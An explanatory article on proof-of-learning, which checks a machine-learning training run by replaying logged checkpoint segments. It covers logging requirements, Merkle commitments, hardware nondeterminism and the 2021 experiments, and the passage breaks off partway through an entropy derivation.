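# Proof-of-learning: checking a training run by replaying its checkpoints

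## What a proof-of-learning is

A proof-of-learning is a record of how a machine-learning model was trained, detailed enough for another party to re-run parts of the training and compare the results. The trainer is the party that trained the model, or claims to have, and the verifier is the party that checks. During training, the trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and records which data was used between them. The verifier later picks some of those intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed and named the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

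### Training, one step at a time

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training is the search for good values, and it usually starts from random ones. The trainer takes a small random portion of the training data, a batch, and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs fall from the right answers on that batch. Calculus then gives the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight moves a short way in the opposite direction. One such move is a training step:

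new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.48.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, so each epoch took 390 steps. They ran 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps, each starting from the weights produced by the previous step.

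Instead of the bare formula, most trainers use an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's move using running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one training step. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that it should include both the weights and the optimizer state, because resuming with only the weights will lead to a different next step. Trainers save checkpoints anyway, to recover from crashes and to go back to the best version.

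### Hashes, signatures and Merkle roots

The remaining ingredients come from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A trainer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint therefore can't later pass off different weights as the originals. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment.

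A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer creates it with a private key and gives out a matching public key, which is all others need to check the signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes using hashes and signatures together to attach training claims to language models. The developer signs a statement that includes the hash of the model file, and a user who downloads the model can confirm that the statement refers to that exact file. The signature shows who made the statement, but a proof-of-learning should show whether the statement is true.

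A long run can produce thousands of checkpoints, and a Merkle tree reduces them to a single commitment. The trainer hashes every checkpoint, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To show later that a checkpoint was among the originals, the trainer sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For 1,024 checkpoints, the trainer sends ten extra hashes.

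Two sets of weights have the same hash only if they are identical. Changing the last decimal place of a single weight produces an unrelated hash. A hash can therefore show whether the trainer later changed the log, but the verifier needs the weights themselves to judge whether a repeated computation came close to the logged result.

### The problem and the 2021 proposal

Finished weights are a list of numbers that doesn't show who computed them or how, and a thief's copy is identical to the owner's. Testing the model can't establish how the weights were produced, because test scores measure only what the model can do. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OVIG* that such tests can also easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted to appear on a secret cue. Repeating the whole training run isn't much use either. It takes as much computation as the original, and two honest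 runs from different random starts end at different weights. Even a repeat with the same start and the same batches diverges from the original because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and software.

Jia and colleagues made use of this irreproducibility. A training run passes through thousands of intermediate sets of weights. As they explain in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post on the method, training is too noisy for anyone to guess those weights in advance. Whoever did the training therefore holds information that someone with only the final weights lacks. A short stretch of the run can still be reproduced approximately, even though the whole run can't.

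The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval, and keeps the batch records, data hashes and settings needed to repeat the run. These make up the training log. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes either the log or its signature with a timestamp, so that a rival can't copy the log and claim to have had it first.

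When a question comes up, the verifier starts with the initial weights. These must either pass a statistical test for a fresh random draw or come with a valid log of their own, as when the trainer built on an existing model. Next the verifier chooses some segments, a segment being the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints, and replays each one: load the first checkpoint, run k steps with the logged batches and settings, and see where the weights end up. The distance between the weights the replay reaches and the weights in the log is the reproduction error. Writing W′ for the former and W for the latter, the segment passes if

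distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance, the largest error the verifier accepts. If any chosen segment fails, the verifier rejects the log.

Jia and colleagues wanted passing verification to be evidence that the trainer did the computation and did it correctly. The verifier has direct evidence only for the segments it replayed and must infer the rest from that sample.

### One segment of a small run

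*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scientific results, using models small enough to follow by hand. One is a network of about 300,000 weights that classifies images as cats or dogs. It trains on 21,248 small images in batches of 128, or 166 steps per epoch. The full run takes 25 epochs, or 4,150 steps, and a checkpoint every 50 steps divides it into 83 segments.

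The 38th segment, for example, covers steps 1,851 to 1,900, in the middle of the twelfth epoch. The trainer saves the weights and Adam's optimizer state after step 1,850. Because the training program flips and crops the images at random, the trainer also saves the state of that random process; otherwise the replay would see different images. The trainer then logs which images went into each of the next fifty batches, 6,400 in all, and the weights after step 1,900. When the epoch ends, the trainer hashes all its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root on a public ledger.

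Suppose a random draw, made after the trainer has committed, selects this segment. The trainer sends the two sets of weights, the saved states, the batch list and the neighbouring hashes. The verifier recomputes the Merkle root and compares it with the one on the ledger, so a trainer who had altered the file since would fail at this point. Then the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, runs the fifty steps and computes

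e = (distance from replayed end to logged end) ÷ (distance from start to replayed end)

The division makes the reproduction error easier to interpret. An e of 0.02 means the replay missed the logged endpoint by 2 per cent of the distance the weights moved in those fifty steps. If e is near 1, the miss was about as large as that distance, and the logged endpoint is poor evidence that anyone ran those steps.

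Nguyen and colleagues replay ten segments for each submission, which for this network is 500 of the 4,150 training steps. Replaying them took 0.88 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 7.0 seconds to train the network from scratch. They ran the replays but did not build the ledger.

### Who would use it

The 2021 proposal was meant for two situations. In the first, a company has released a model, or someone has stolen it, and two parties each claim to have made it. The trainer is whoever claims to have done the work, and the verifier is a court or another arbiter. "Ownership" here means something closer to having paid for the computation than to holding legal title.

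In the second, a model owner spreads the training over many machines that belong to other people. Each worker keeps a log, and the owner acts as verifier. The check should catch wrong results whether they come from failed hardware or from an operator trying to sabotage the run. This use has become more common since 2021. Su and colleagues describe organisations that take an open model and hire a cloud provider to train it further on their own data, but can see little of what the provider runs. A provider could save money by skipping some of the work.

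Shavit later proposed that governments use the idea to enforce rules on very large training runs and check each other's compliance. AI chips would keep occasional hashes of the weights in their memory, and developers would have to produce a training log that accounts for them. The verifier could then work out from the log how much computing power went into the model and what data the developer used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) focused on the claims about data and tested ways to check them on two language models. Partial re-running has since become standard in plans for AI treaties, though no such regime exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that data centres keep a register of what their chips did and that inspectors re-run some of the entries. Baker, Kulp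 and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine a similar check with power meters and other sensors.

Researchers have also used replay to back up published results. The cat-and-dog example comes from that work, as does the system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which adds occasional replays to a signed chain of training records. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights.

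### Two cost requirements and six design goals

Jia and colleagues stated what the scheme has to achieve as two inequalities between expected costs, counting both computation and storage:

cost of checking ≤ cost of training

cost of faking ≤ cost of training must never hold strictly; that is, cost of training ≤ cost of faking

The first inequality makes checking worthwhile, since a verifier that needed more computation than the trainer might as well train its own model. Replaying a sample of segments easily satisfies it, but a complete scheme may not. Nguyen and colleagues also have the verifier do a full training run for reference, and their total is 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation needed for one retraining.

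The second inequality requires only that faking a log be unprofitable. An impostor who has to redo all the training to produce a log gains nothing by stealing the model, so this standard is sensible for an ownership dispute. It is too weak for a treaty, where the trainer did carry out a run and wants to hide what it was. Shavit expects that such a trainer might willingly use twice the compute. Even the weaker standard has proved hard to meet. Jia and colleagues supported it with experiments and a conjecture, not a proof, and others have since forged logs using less compute than honest training takes.

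They also set six design goals:

- Correctness: an honest log passes with high probability.
- Security: the verifier detects a forged log with high probability.
- Efficient verification: checking ideally costs less than producing the log, and it works on hardware different from the trainer's.
- Generality: the method suits models of varying kind and complexity.
- Limited overhead: logging adds little to the cost of training.
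- Concision: the log is small relative to the number of training steps, and ideally of constant size.

Generality and low overhead are fairly easy to achieve, because the method only adds record-keeping and leaves the training procedure alone. Concision is harder, because the log grows with the length of the run. For the cat-and-dog network, a full set of checkpoints takes up 292 megabytes, while the weights of the model would fit in little more than one megabyte.

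### How it differs from proof-of-work

The name echoes proof-of-work, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced in 1992 as a defence against junk email. The sender has to solve a puzzle for each message, which takes little computing time for one message but a lot for a million. Bitcoin also uses proof-of-work. Its miners search for a number that makes the hash of a block of transactions begin with enough zeros. Finding one takes an enormous number of tries, but checking it takes a single hash.

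Proof-of-work and proof-of-learning both offer evidence that somebody spent computing power. A proof-of-work puzzle is designed to require a lot of computation, whereas a proof-of-learning documents training the trainer wanted to do anyway and should add as little work as possible. Anyone can tell almost at once whether a puzzle solution is right, but a verifier of training has to redo part of the work and then decide whether the result is close enough. The verifier therefore saves less computation relative to the trainer than in proof-of-work, and has to allow a margin of error that proof-of-work doesn't have.

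Some blockchain designers use "proof-of-learning" to mean something else. In *SEDULity* (2025), it means a blockchain in which miners train models instead of solving puzzles, so that their computation is useful.

Watermarking, another way to claim ownership of a model, trains the network to give telltale answers to secret inputs. This requires altering the training, and a thief may be able to remove the watermark. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier without revealing the private data or re-running anything, but proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

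## What the trainer records and commits to

A verifier can replay only what the trainer recorded during training. Nobody can reconstruct a lost batch list or a discarded optimizer state afterwards, so the trainer must decide what to save before the first step. Jia and colleagues specify a minimum record in a nineteen-line algorithm, and later schemes have mostly added to it.

### The 2021 logging algorithm

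The trainer starts with the dataset, the number of epochs E, the number of steps per epoch S, the checkpointing interval k and the verifier's public key. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Open four empty lists, for weights, batch indices, data hashes and settings.
2. If the model starts from scratch, write down the recipe for drawing random weights and draw them. Otherwise load the weights of the existing model.
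3. At the start of each epoch, shuffle the dataset and cut it into S batches.
4. Take one training step on the next batch.
5. Add three entries for that step: the index numbers of the examples in the batch, a hash of the examples themselves, and the settings in force, such as the learning rate.
6. If the step number is a multiple of k, add the weights as they stood before the step. Otherwise add a blank.
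7. After the last epoch, encrypt the four lists with the verifier's public key and sign the result with the trainer's private key.

With one checkpoint per epoch, a run as long as those in the 2021 experiments produces 78,000 entries each for batches, hashes and settings, but only 200 sets of weights, the last from step 77,610. The algorithm as printed never saves the final weights, so the last segment has no endpoint. The code that Jia and colleagues released does save the final weights.

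The verifier starts from one set of saved weights, replays the training steps, and compares the result with a later set. The batch indices fix which examples went into each step, so the trainer can't name different batches later. Because an index doesn't fix an example's contents, the trainer also records hashes of the data. If the trainer edits example 4,071 after the run, the hash of every batch that contained it no longer matches.

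The hashes also let a trainer with private data hold it back. In what Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the trainer publishes the hashes and hands over actual examples only for the segments the verifier asks about. This protects less than it seems to. If the verifier replays a share p of the steps in every epoch, it can expect to see this fraction of the dataset:

1 − (1 − p)^E

If one ten-step segment is replayed out of the 390 steps in each epoch, the chance p that a given picture is in that segment is about 2.6 per cent. Over 200 epochs, 99.4 per cent of the 50,000 pictures, or all but about 280, appear in at least one replayed segment.

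The verifier uses the settings to determine which update rule to apply. Jia and colleagues also require the optimizer and the other algorithms in the log to come from a list of accepted ones. Otherwise, a trainer could define "training" in whatever way fit the logged weights.

The trainer encrypts the log and adds a timestamped signature so that a rival can't pass the log off as its own. The trainer has to know who the verifier will be in order to encrypt the log. The signature covers the encrypted log, so if a different arbiter hears the case, a copy encrypted for that arbiter won't match the signature. The trainer could avoid this problem by also signing a hash of the unencrypted log.

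The released code is a research demonstration and skips several of these protections. It doesn't encrypt or sign anything. It makes a single hash of all the training images, without their labels, whereas the paper specifies one hash per batch. It also relies on the verifier to enter the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs that the trainer used.

### What a replay needs besides weights

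The damage from a missing optimizer state is easy to work out. The released code trains its image classifiers with momentum, which means that the optimizer keeps a running velocity for each weight:

velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + gradient

new weight = old weight − learning rate × velocity

Suppose the gradient for some weight has been 1.0 for a long time. The velocity has then settled at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the next step moves the weight by 0.10. A replay that loads the weights but starts with a velocity of zero moves it by only 0.01, and takes 22 steps to reach nine-tenths of the correct velocity. An honest trainer could fail the check for this reason alone. The printed algorithm lists only weights, but the released code also saves the optimizer state.

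The trainer also saves the position in the learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-20, the smaller of the two image classifiers in the 2021 experiments, the code divides the learning rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. If a replay of the last fifty epochs started with the original learning rate, its steps would be a hundred times too large.

Ordinary checkpoints already contain most of this. In *Checkpointing in a Training Loop*, a guide to the Orbax library for saving models built with the JAX framework, the example checkpoint contains the parameters, the optimizer state and the step number. That is enough to recover from a crash, because a trainer who resumes with a different shuffle of the data still gets a good model. But a verifier also needs the original data order to reproduce the same weights.

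Training uses randomness to order the data and to augment it by flipping and cropping images. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The random numbers come from a generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. The trainer can log the outcomes, save the generator's internal state at each checkpoint, or fix the seed in advance.

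Jia and colleagues log the resulting data order. Their released code also flips and crops the images at random, but it saves neither a seed nor a state for these changes. A replay therefore trains on differently cropped images, which adds to the reproduction error. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this in SciCheck by saving the augmentation state at the start of each segment.

In OVIG, Su and colleagues have the model owner publish the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision with the job, before the hired provider starts. The provider therefore can't try several data orders and keep the most convenient one. A seed is also much smaller than the log of a 2021 run, which contains about ten million index numbers. But a seed reproduces the data order only with the same generator and shuffling code, so a library update that changes either one can make it useless.

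Replaying a step also requires the training program. Liu and Sharma use the compiled training step, a self-contained program whose output depends only on the weights, optimizer state and data fed into it. The record of the run begins with a hash of that program, so a verifier can tell whether the step being replayed is the one the trainer declared, even if the trainer keeps the program secret.

SciCheck and OVIG both settle more in advance than the 2021 scheme does, and OVIG settles the most:

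| | 2021 scheme, Jia and colleagues | SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | OVIG, Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | Nothing specific to the run | Dataset, architecture, settings, procedure | Starting model, dataset, settings, seeds, number of steps, acceptance limits |
| Weights | Every k steps | Start and end of every segment | Trained weights at every segment boundary |
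| Optimizer state | In the released code only | Start of every segment | Every segment boundary, if the optimizer has a state |
| Data order | Index numbers for every batch | Index numbers for every batch | Follows from the published settings |
| Data contents | Hash of every batch | Dataset named in advance | Merkle root of the dataset |
| Other randomness | Not specified | Augmentation state | Published seeds |
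| Commitment | Signature on the encrypted log | Merkle root after each epoch | Merkle roots after training |

OVIG can save only the trained weights because it deals with fine-tuning, which often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In the run that Su and colleagues used to estimate costs, the provider trained about 25 million of a language model's roughly four billion weights. The verifier takes the rest from the starting model.

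### Justifying the starting point

Replay can show that one checkpoint leads to the next, but the first checkpoint has no earlier one to replay from. If the trainer started from an existing model, the log covers only the training done after that point, so the verifier has to determine whether the starting weights were newly initialized.

Initial weights are random but follow a known distribution, usually a normal or uniform one centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. In ResNet-20, the standard deviation is √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer. One of its early layers has 144 inputs per unit, so the initial weights there should have a standard deviation of about 0.118.

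Jia and colleagues compare each layer with its recipe using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The verifier sorts the layer's weights and finds the largest gap between the actual and the predicted distribution:

D = max over x of |share of weights below x − predicted share below x|

The verifier uses D and the number of weights to compute a p-value, the probability that a genuine random draw would show a gap at least that large. The log fails if the p-value for any layer is below 0.01. The layer in the example has 2,304 weights, so a gap of about 3.4 percentage points is enough to fail the log. The recipe must come from a public list so that a trainer can't make up a distribution to match the weights.

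The test is very sensitive to training. Jia and colleagues trained both of their networks from fresh weights and repeated the test after each step. On average, ResNet-20 failed after 7 steps and the much deeper ResNet-50 after 1. At that point both networks were barely more accurate than guessing. ResNet-20 was right 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and ResNet-50 was right 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent.

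The threshold applies to each layer separately, which makes an honest trainer more likely to be rejected. The released code runs 21 tests on ResNet-20. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on random weights, the chance that at least one fails and an honest start is falsely rejected is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19 per cent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0005. Jia and colleagues recommend a correction only for layers that aren't initialised independently, but the 19 per cent figure already assumes independent layers, so independently initialised layers need it too.

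Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means that the values in each layer are distributed like a fresh random draw, which doesn't prove that they were drawn at random. If the parties can agree on the starting weights beforehand, they don't need the statistical test. In OVIG the owner publishes a hash of the starting model, and Liu and Sharma give their verifier the complete initial weights and optimizer state.

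A fine-tuned model fails the test by design because it starts from already trained weights, so Jia and colleagues require a chain of logs. The trainer supplies the new model's log and the earlier model's log. If the earlier model was also fine-tuned, the trainer adds its predecessor's log, and so on back to a random start. The verifier can look up the verdict on any log it has already accepted, but it has to check the rest.

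The whole chain passes only if every log in it passes, so the acceptance rates multiply:

chain's acceptance rate = rate of log 1 × rate of log 2 × … × rate of log n

If an honest log passes 99 per cent of the time, a chain of ten passes 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90 per cent. The chain passes about 60 per cent of the time if each log's rate is 95 per cent, and about 99 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this effect limits very long chains. The pass rates for the chain assume that the logs fail independently, but a verifier whose hardware drifts more than expected may well reject several honest logs in the same chain.

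A single missing log breaks the chain, whatever the acceptance rates. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can't make up for the original developer's failure to keep a log. This matters less when a customer hires a provider to fine-tune a model the customer chose, because the customer only wants to know what the provider did to it.

### Committing to checkpoints

Jia and colleagues considered using Merkle trees to save storage but decided against them. The trainer would keep only a hash of each checkpoint, which takes almost no space, and the verifier would recompute the weights, hash them and compare the hashes. But recomputed weights are never quite the same, so the hashes wouldn't match even for an honest trainer, and the verifier couldn't tell numerical drift from a complete fabrication.

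Jia and colleagues mention two kinds of function that tolerate small differences: fuzzy extractors and locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give nearby inputs the same output. Both require choosing in advance how large a difference to tolerate. They expect it to be hard to find one limit that works for every run length, checkpointing interval and number of replayed segments, and they leave the design to others.

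The later schemes use ordinary hashes but give up the storage saving, so the trainer keeps the full checkpoints. The verifier checks them in two stages, as in the cat-and-dog example. First, the logged files must match the Merkle root exactly, which is possible because they are copies, not recomputed results. Then the verifier checks the replayed weights, which only need to be within the tolerance of the logged ones.

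The trainer has to publish the root before anyone draws the segments. In SciCheck the trainer publishes a root after every epoch, so it can delete most checkpoints along the way. In OVIG the provider posts two roots after training, one for the finished model and one for the whole sequence of checkpoints. Su and colleagues hash each checkpoint together with its position in the sequence, so the provider can't present the 40th checkpoint as the 70th.

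Another option is to make honest replays agree exactly. Gensyn's *Verde*, a system for checking machine learning on untrusted computers, comes with a library that fixes the order in which a chip carries out floating-point operations. Otherwise, different chips, even two Nvidia models, add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. With the order fixed, honest machines produce identical bits, so comparing hashes is enough. The trainer has to use the library from the first step, though, because a log made without it can't be checked this way.

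Liu and Sharma also compare hashes directly. In their system the replay runs during training, on the trainer's own chips, so there is no second machine whose results could differ. At each step, a program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors and hashes the result, which is much smaller than the full matrix. This gives them a commitment for every step without a saved checkpoint for each. However, the verifier has to trust that the trainer hasn't tampered with the checking program, which runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma state this as an assumption and obfuscate the program to make tampering difficult.

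### Joining the segments

Suppose every segment the verifier replays comes out right. The verifier still has to know that the segments belong to one run and that this run produced the model under discussion. Two equalities settle that:

end weights of each segment = starting weights of the next

end weights of the last segment = weights of the delivered model

The verifier can require exact equality here, since both sides should be copies of the same saved weights. It only needs to compare hashes, which takes little compute even for the whole run, including the segments nobody replays.

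In the 2021 scheme the first equality holds automatically because the log contains a single list of weights, and each entry is both the end of one segment and the start of the next. OVIG uses the same structure. A million training steps in segments of 2,000 make 500 segments but only 501 checkpoints, so the provider cannot supply two versions of the same boundary. Su and colleagues also require the first checkpoint to match the owner's starting model, the last to match the returned model, and any weights outside the part the provider was hired to train to stay unchanged. The auditors check all this before they draw any segments.

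SciCheck's log has separate entries for the end of one segment and the start of the next, and the published protocol doesn't require them to match. Nor does it require the last segment to end at the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave the check to a full implementation, noting that the verifier would need only the committed hashes. The trainer would have to hash the weights separately, because SciCheck saves the optimizer and augmentation states with the weights at the start of a segment, but only the weights at the end. Otherwise the two hashes would differ even when the weights agree. Until someone adds this check, SciCheck's replays are evidence about individual segments, and the verifier has to trust the trainer that those segments lead to the submitted model.

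The optimizer state must also carry over from segment to segment. The released 2021 code loads the logged state at the start of a replay but compares only the weights at the end, so the verifier accepts each new optimizer state without checking it. Su and colleagues' OVIG also compares the optimizer states, but it is not meant to stop attacks aimed specifically at them. Liu and Sharma record hashes of the weights and optimizer state before and after every step, and their verifier checks that each "after" hash matches the next "before" hash. The verifier also applies the shrinking procedure to the delivered model and looks for the resulting hash in the record.

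*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which uses zero-knowledge proofs in place of replay, makes each hash depend on the one before:

next hash = H(previous hash, hash of the update, learning rate, step details)

The step details include the step number and a commitment to the batch. If someone removes or reorders steps, every hash from that point on changes, so a verifier who knows the final hash can detect a change anywhere in the run.

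### What makes a log uncheckable later

Most of these faults cost little to prevent during training, and hardly any can be repaired afterwards.

- The checkpoints contain weights but no optimizer state, or the trainer didn't record the position in the learning-rate schedule.
- The trainer saved a seed for the data order but not the version of the code that turned the seed into batches.
- Augmentation or dropout used random numbers that nobody saved.
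- The dataset has changed or disappeared. The hashes will reveal that a replacement is different, but they can't bring back the original.
- Someone converted the checkpoints to a new file format and deleted the old files. The numbers may be identical, but the hashes no longer match. The log should state exactly which bytes the trainer hashed, and in what order.
- The trainer published a Merkle root and later deleted checkpoints to free up space before the verifier had drawn its segments.
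- The run crashed and the restart damaged the log. In the released 2021 code, restarting a run that saves every step overwrites the batch list with only the batches still to come, so the earlier checkpoints lose their data record.
- The trainer altered the model after the last logged step, for instance by averaging several checkpoints or rounding the weights to make the file smaller. The log then ends at a different model from the one delivered, unless the trainer recorded the alteration as a further step that the verifier can repeat.
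- The starting model has no log of its own, and the parties never agreed to take it as given.
- The only surviving copy of the log is encrypted, and nobody has the key any more.

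## How far an honest replay drifts from the log

Even with a complete log, an honest replay usually produces weights that differ slightly from the saved ones, because different machines round numbers differently. The size of this gap limits how strict the check can be.

### Why the same step gives different bits

Computers store weights and gradients as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result to that many digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

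(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

Rounding removes each 0.4 on the top line. The bottom line adds the two 0.4s first, and their sum is large enough to change the result.

The same thing happens in later digits with the 32-bit numbers that many training programs use. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The sum is about 23.3828144 in that order and 23.3828125 if the last two numbers are swapped. These results differ by only about two millionths, but they fall on different sides of a rounding boundary, so rounding them to 16 bits gives 23.390625 and 23.375, a gap 8,192 times as large. Low precision generally makes the problem worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a sum whose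 order makes no difference in 32 bits but does in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

A single number inside a neural network may be the sum of thousands of products. A graphics chip (GPU) splits such a sum among many small processors and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the number of processors and on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation. When a trainer spreads each batch over several chips, the layout of the cluster also matters, because the chips add their gradients together. Even on one chip, the way a sum is computed can vary from run to run, because memory delays change which partial sums are ready first and some libraries choose between kernels automatically.

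Order isn't the only cause. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several others that they had to deal with when they trained a language model to be repeatable on any common hardware:

- Some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default.
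- The same random seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU.
- Ordinary data loaders change the batch order when the number of chips changes.

Donaghy and colleagues also distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible computation, as they define it, must also give the same bits on different hardware. PyTorch, the software library behind much of this research, has a deterministic mode, but it helps only with repeats on the same machine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the PyTorch project's guidance that a trainer can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally can't count on identical bits with another GPU design or another version. A verifier who replays a log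 years later may not have the original chip or software release.

### A yardstick for the error

A reproduction error of 0.07 or 70 means little by itself, so Jia and colleagues compare it with the reference distance, the average distance between two independently trained models. These models have the same architecture, dataset and initialization method, but different random starting weights and batch orders.

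The usual measure is the L2 distance. For every weight, take the difference between the two models, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

distance(W′, W) = √( Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² )

The normalized reproduction error is then

largest distance(W′, W) over all segments ÷ reference distance

A normalized error near 0 means every replay landed close to the log, and one near 1 means the worst replay was about as far from the log as an unrelated model would be. The tolerance has to fit between the largest honest error and the reference distance, so the check works only if the normalized error is well below 1.

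### The 2021 experiments

Jia and colleagues measured the error on full 200-epoch runs of their two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each replay used the same starting weights, batch order and training settings as the original run.

In one version the interval k was a single step, so the replay returned to the logged weights after every step and errors could not build up. In the other, k was the whole run of 78,000 steps. Jia and colleagues also repeated the whole-run test in PyTorch's deterministic mode.

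| Normalized L2 error | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |
| Reference distance (not normalized) | 71.4 | 58.2 |

For ResNet-20, replaying the whole run produced a model at an L2 distance of about 68 from the original. Two unrelated models are about 71 apart, so sharing a starting point and batch order barely reduced the distance.

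The ResNet-50 results are less extreme, especially when measured by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two weight vectors and is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated ResNet-50 models have a cosine distance of about 0.85, but the whole-run replay was only about 0.32 from its original. For ResNet-20 the corresponding figures are 0.83 and 0.76. The ResNet-50 replay therefore drifted a long way but stayed much closer to its original than an unrelated model would be. Some of this resemblance may come from the starting weights, which the replay and its original share but the unrelated models don't.

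Between these extremes, the error grows with the checkpoint interval. At one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390, it was substantially below its value for the whole run. On CIFAR-10 it was also below the 0.569 achieved in deterministic mode, although that error was measured over 78,000 steps rather than 390. Jia and colleagues concluded that the checkpoints many trainers already save once an epoch are close enough together, which matters because shorter intervals take more storage.

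With k = 12, the error changed little at learning rates of about 0.1 and below, but rose sharply at 1. Jia and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable at such a high rate, so a tiny difference leads to distinct weights within a few steps. The small change at lower rates is a little surprising, since the learning rate multiplies any rounding error in the gradient along with the gradient itself.

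PyTorch's deterministic mode cut the whole-run error by about 40 per cent on ResNet-20 but made no difference on ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues think the main source of randomness in ResNet-50 lies outside the operations this mode controls. Deterministic mode also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The remaining error has at least two possible causes. According to *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), a later post on the group's research blog, the logging and the replay ran on two different machines, and deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical results across different hardware. The other possible cause is that the released code flips and crops images without recording how. If the published experiments used that code, part of the measured drift didn't come from rounding. In that case, 0.955 is a fair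 measure of how badly that log reproduces, but it overstates the drift from hardware alone.

The reference distance is also a coarse unit for short segments, because it reflects two complete training runs, while a few steps may move the weights by only a tiny fraction of it. An error of 0.001 on this scale could still be a sizeable part of one step's movement. SciCheck's error e avoids this problem because it is relative to the segment's own movement. Nguyen and colleagues set each tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays. For their cat-and-dog network, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so the largest honest errors were between 0.5 and 8.4 per cent of the movement in fifty steps. That is a wide spread for one kind of network on one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to GPU convolutions, the network's image-filtering operations, which don't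 always repeat bit for bit.

### The entropy-growth theorem

Jia and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why long runs are hard to repeat. They write a training step as the usual update plus a noise term z for everything the hardware and low-level software contribute:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η × gradientₜ + zₜ

Here η is the learning rate. They assume that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, meaning that the noise at one step doesn't depend on the noise at any other and follows the same distribution throughout training.

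The theorem concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits. Jia and colleagues work with the entropy rate, the uncertainty that each new step adds in the long run. Adding up the steps one by one leads to the same place:

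1. The next weights depend on the current weights, the batch and the settings, but not on how training reached the current weights. Mathematicians call this a Markov process.
2. The uncertainty about the whole path is therefore the uncertainty about the start plus the uncertainty that each step adds.
3. Once the current weights, the batch and the settings are known, only the noise remains uncertain. Each step adds H(z).
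4. The noise has the same distribution at every step, so T steps add T times as much:

H(W₀, …, W_T) = H(W₀) + T × H(z)

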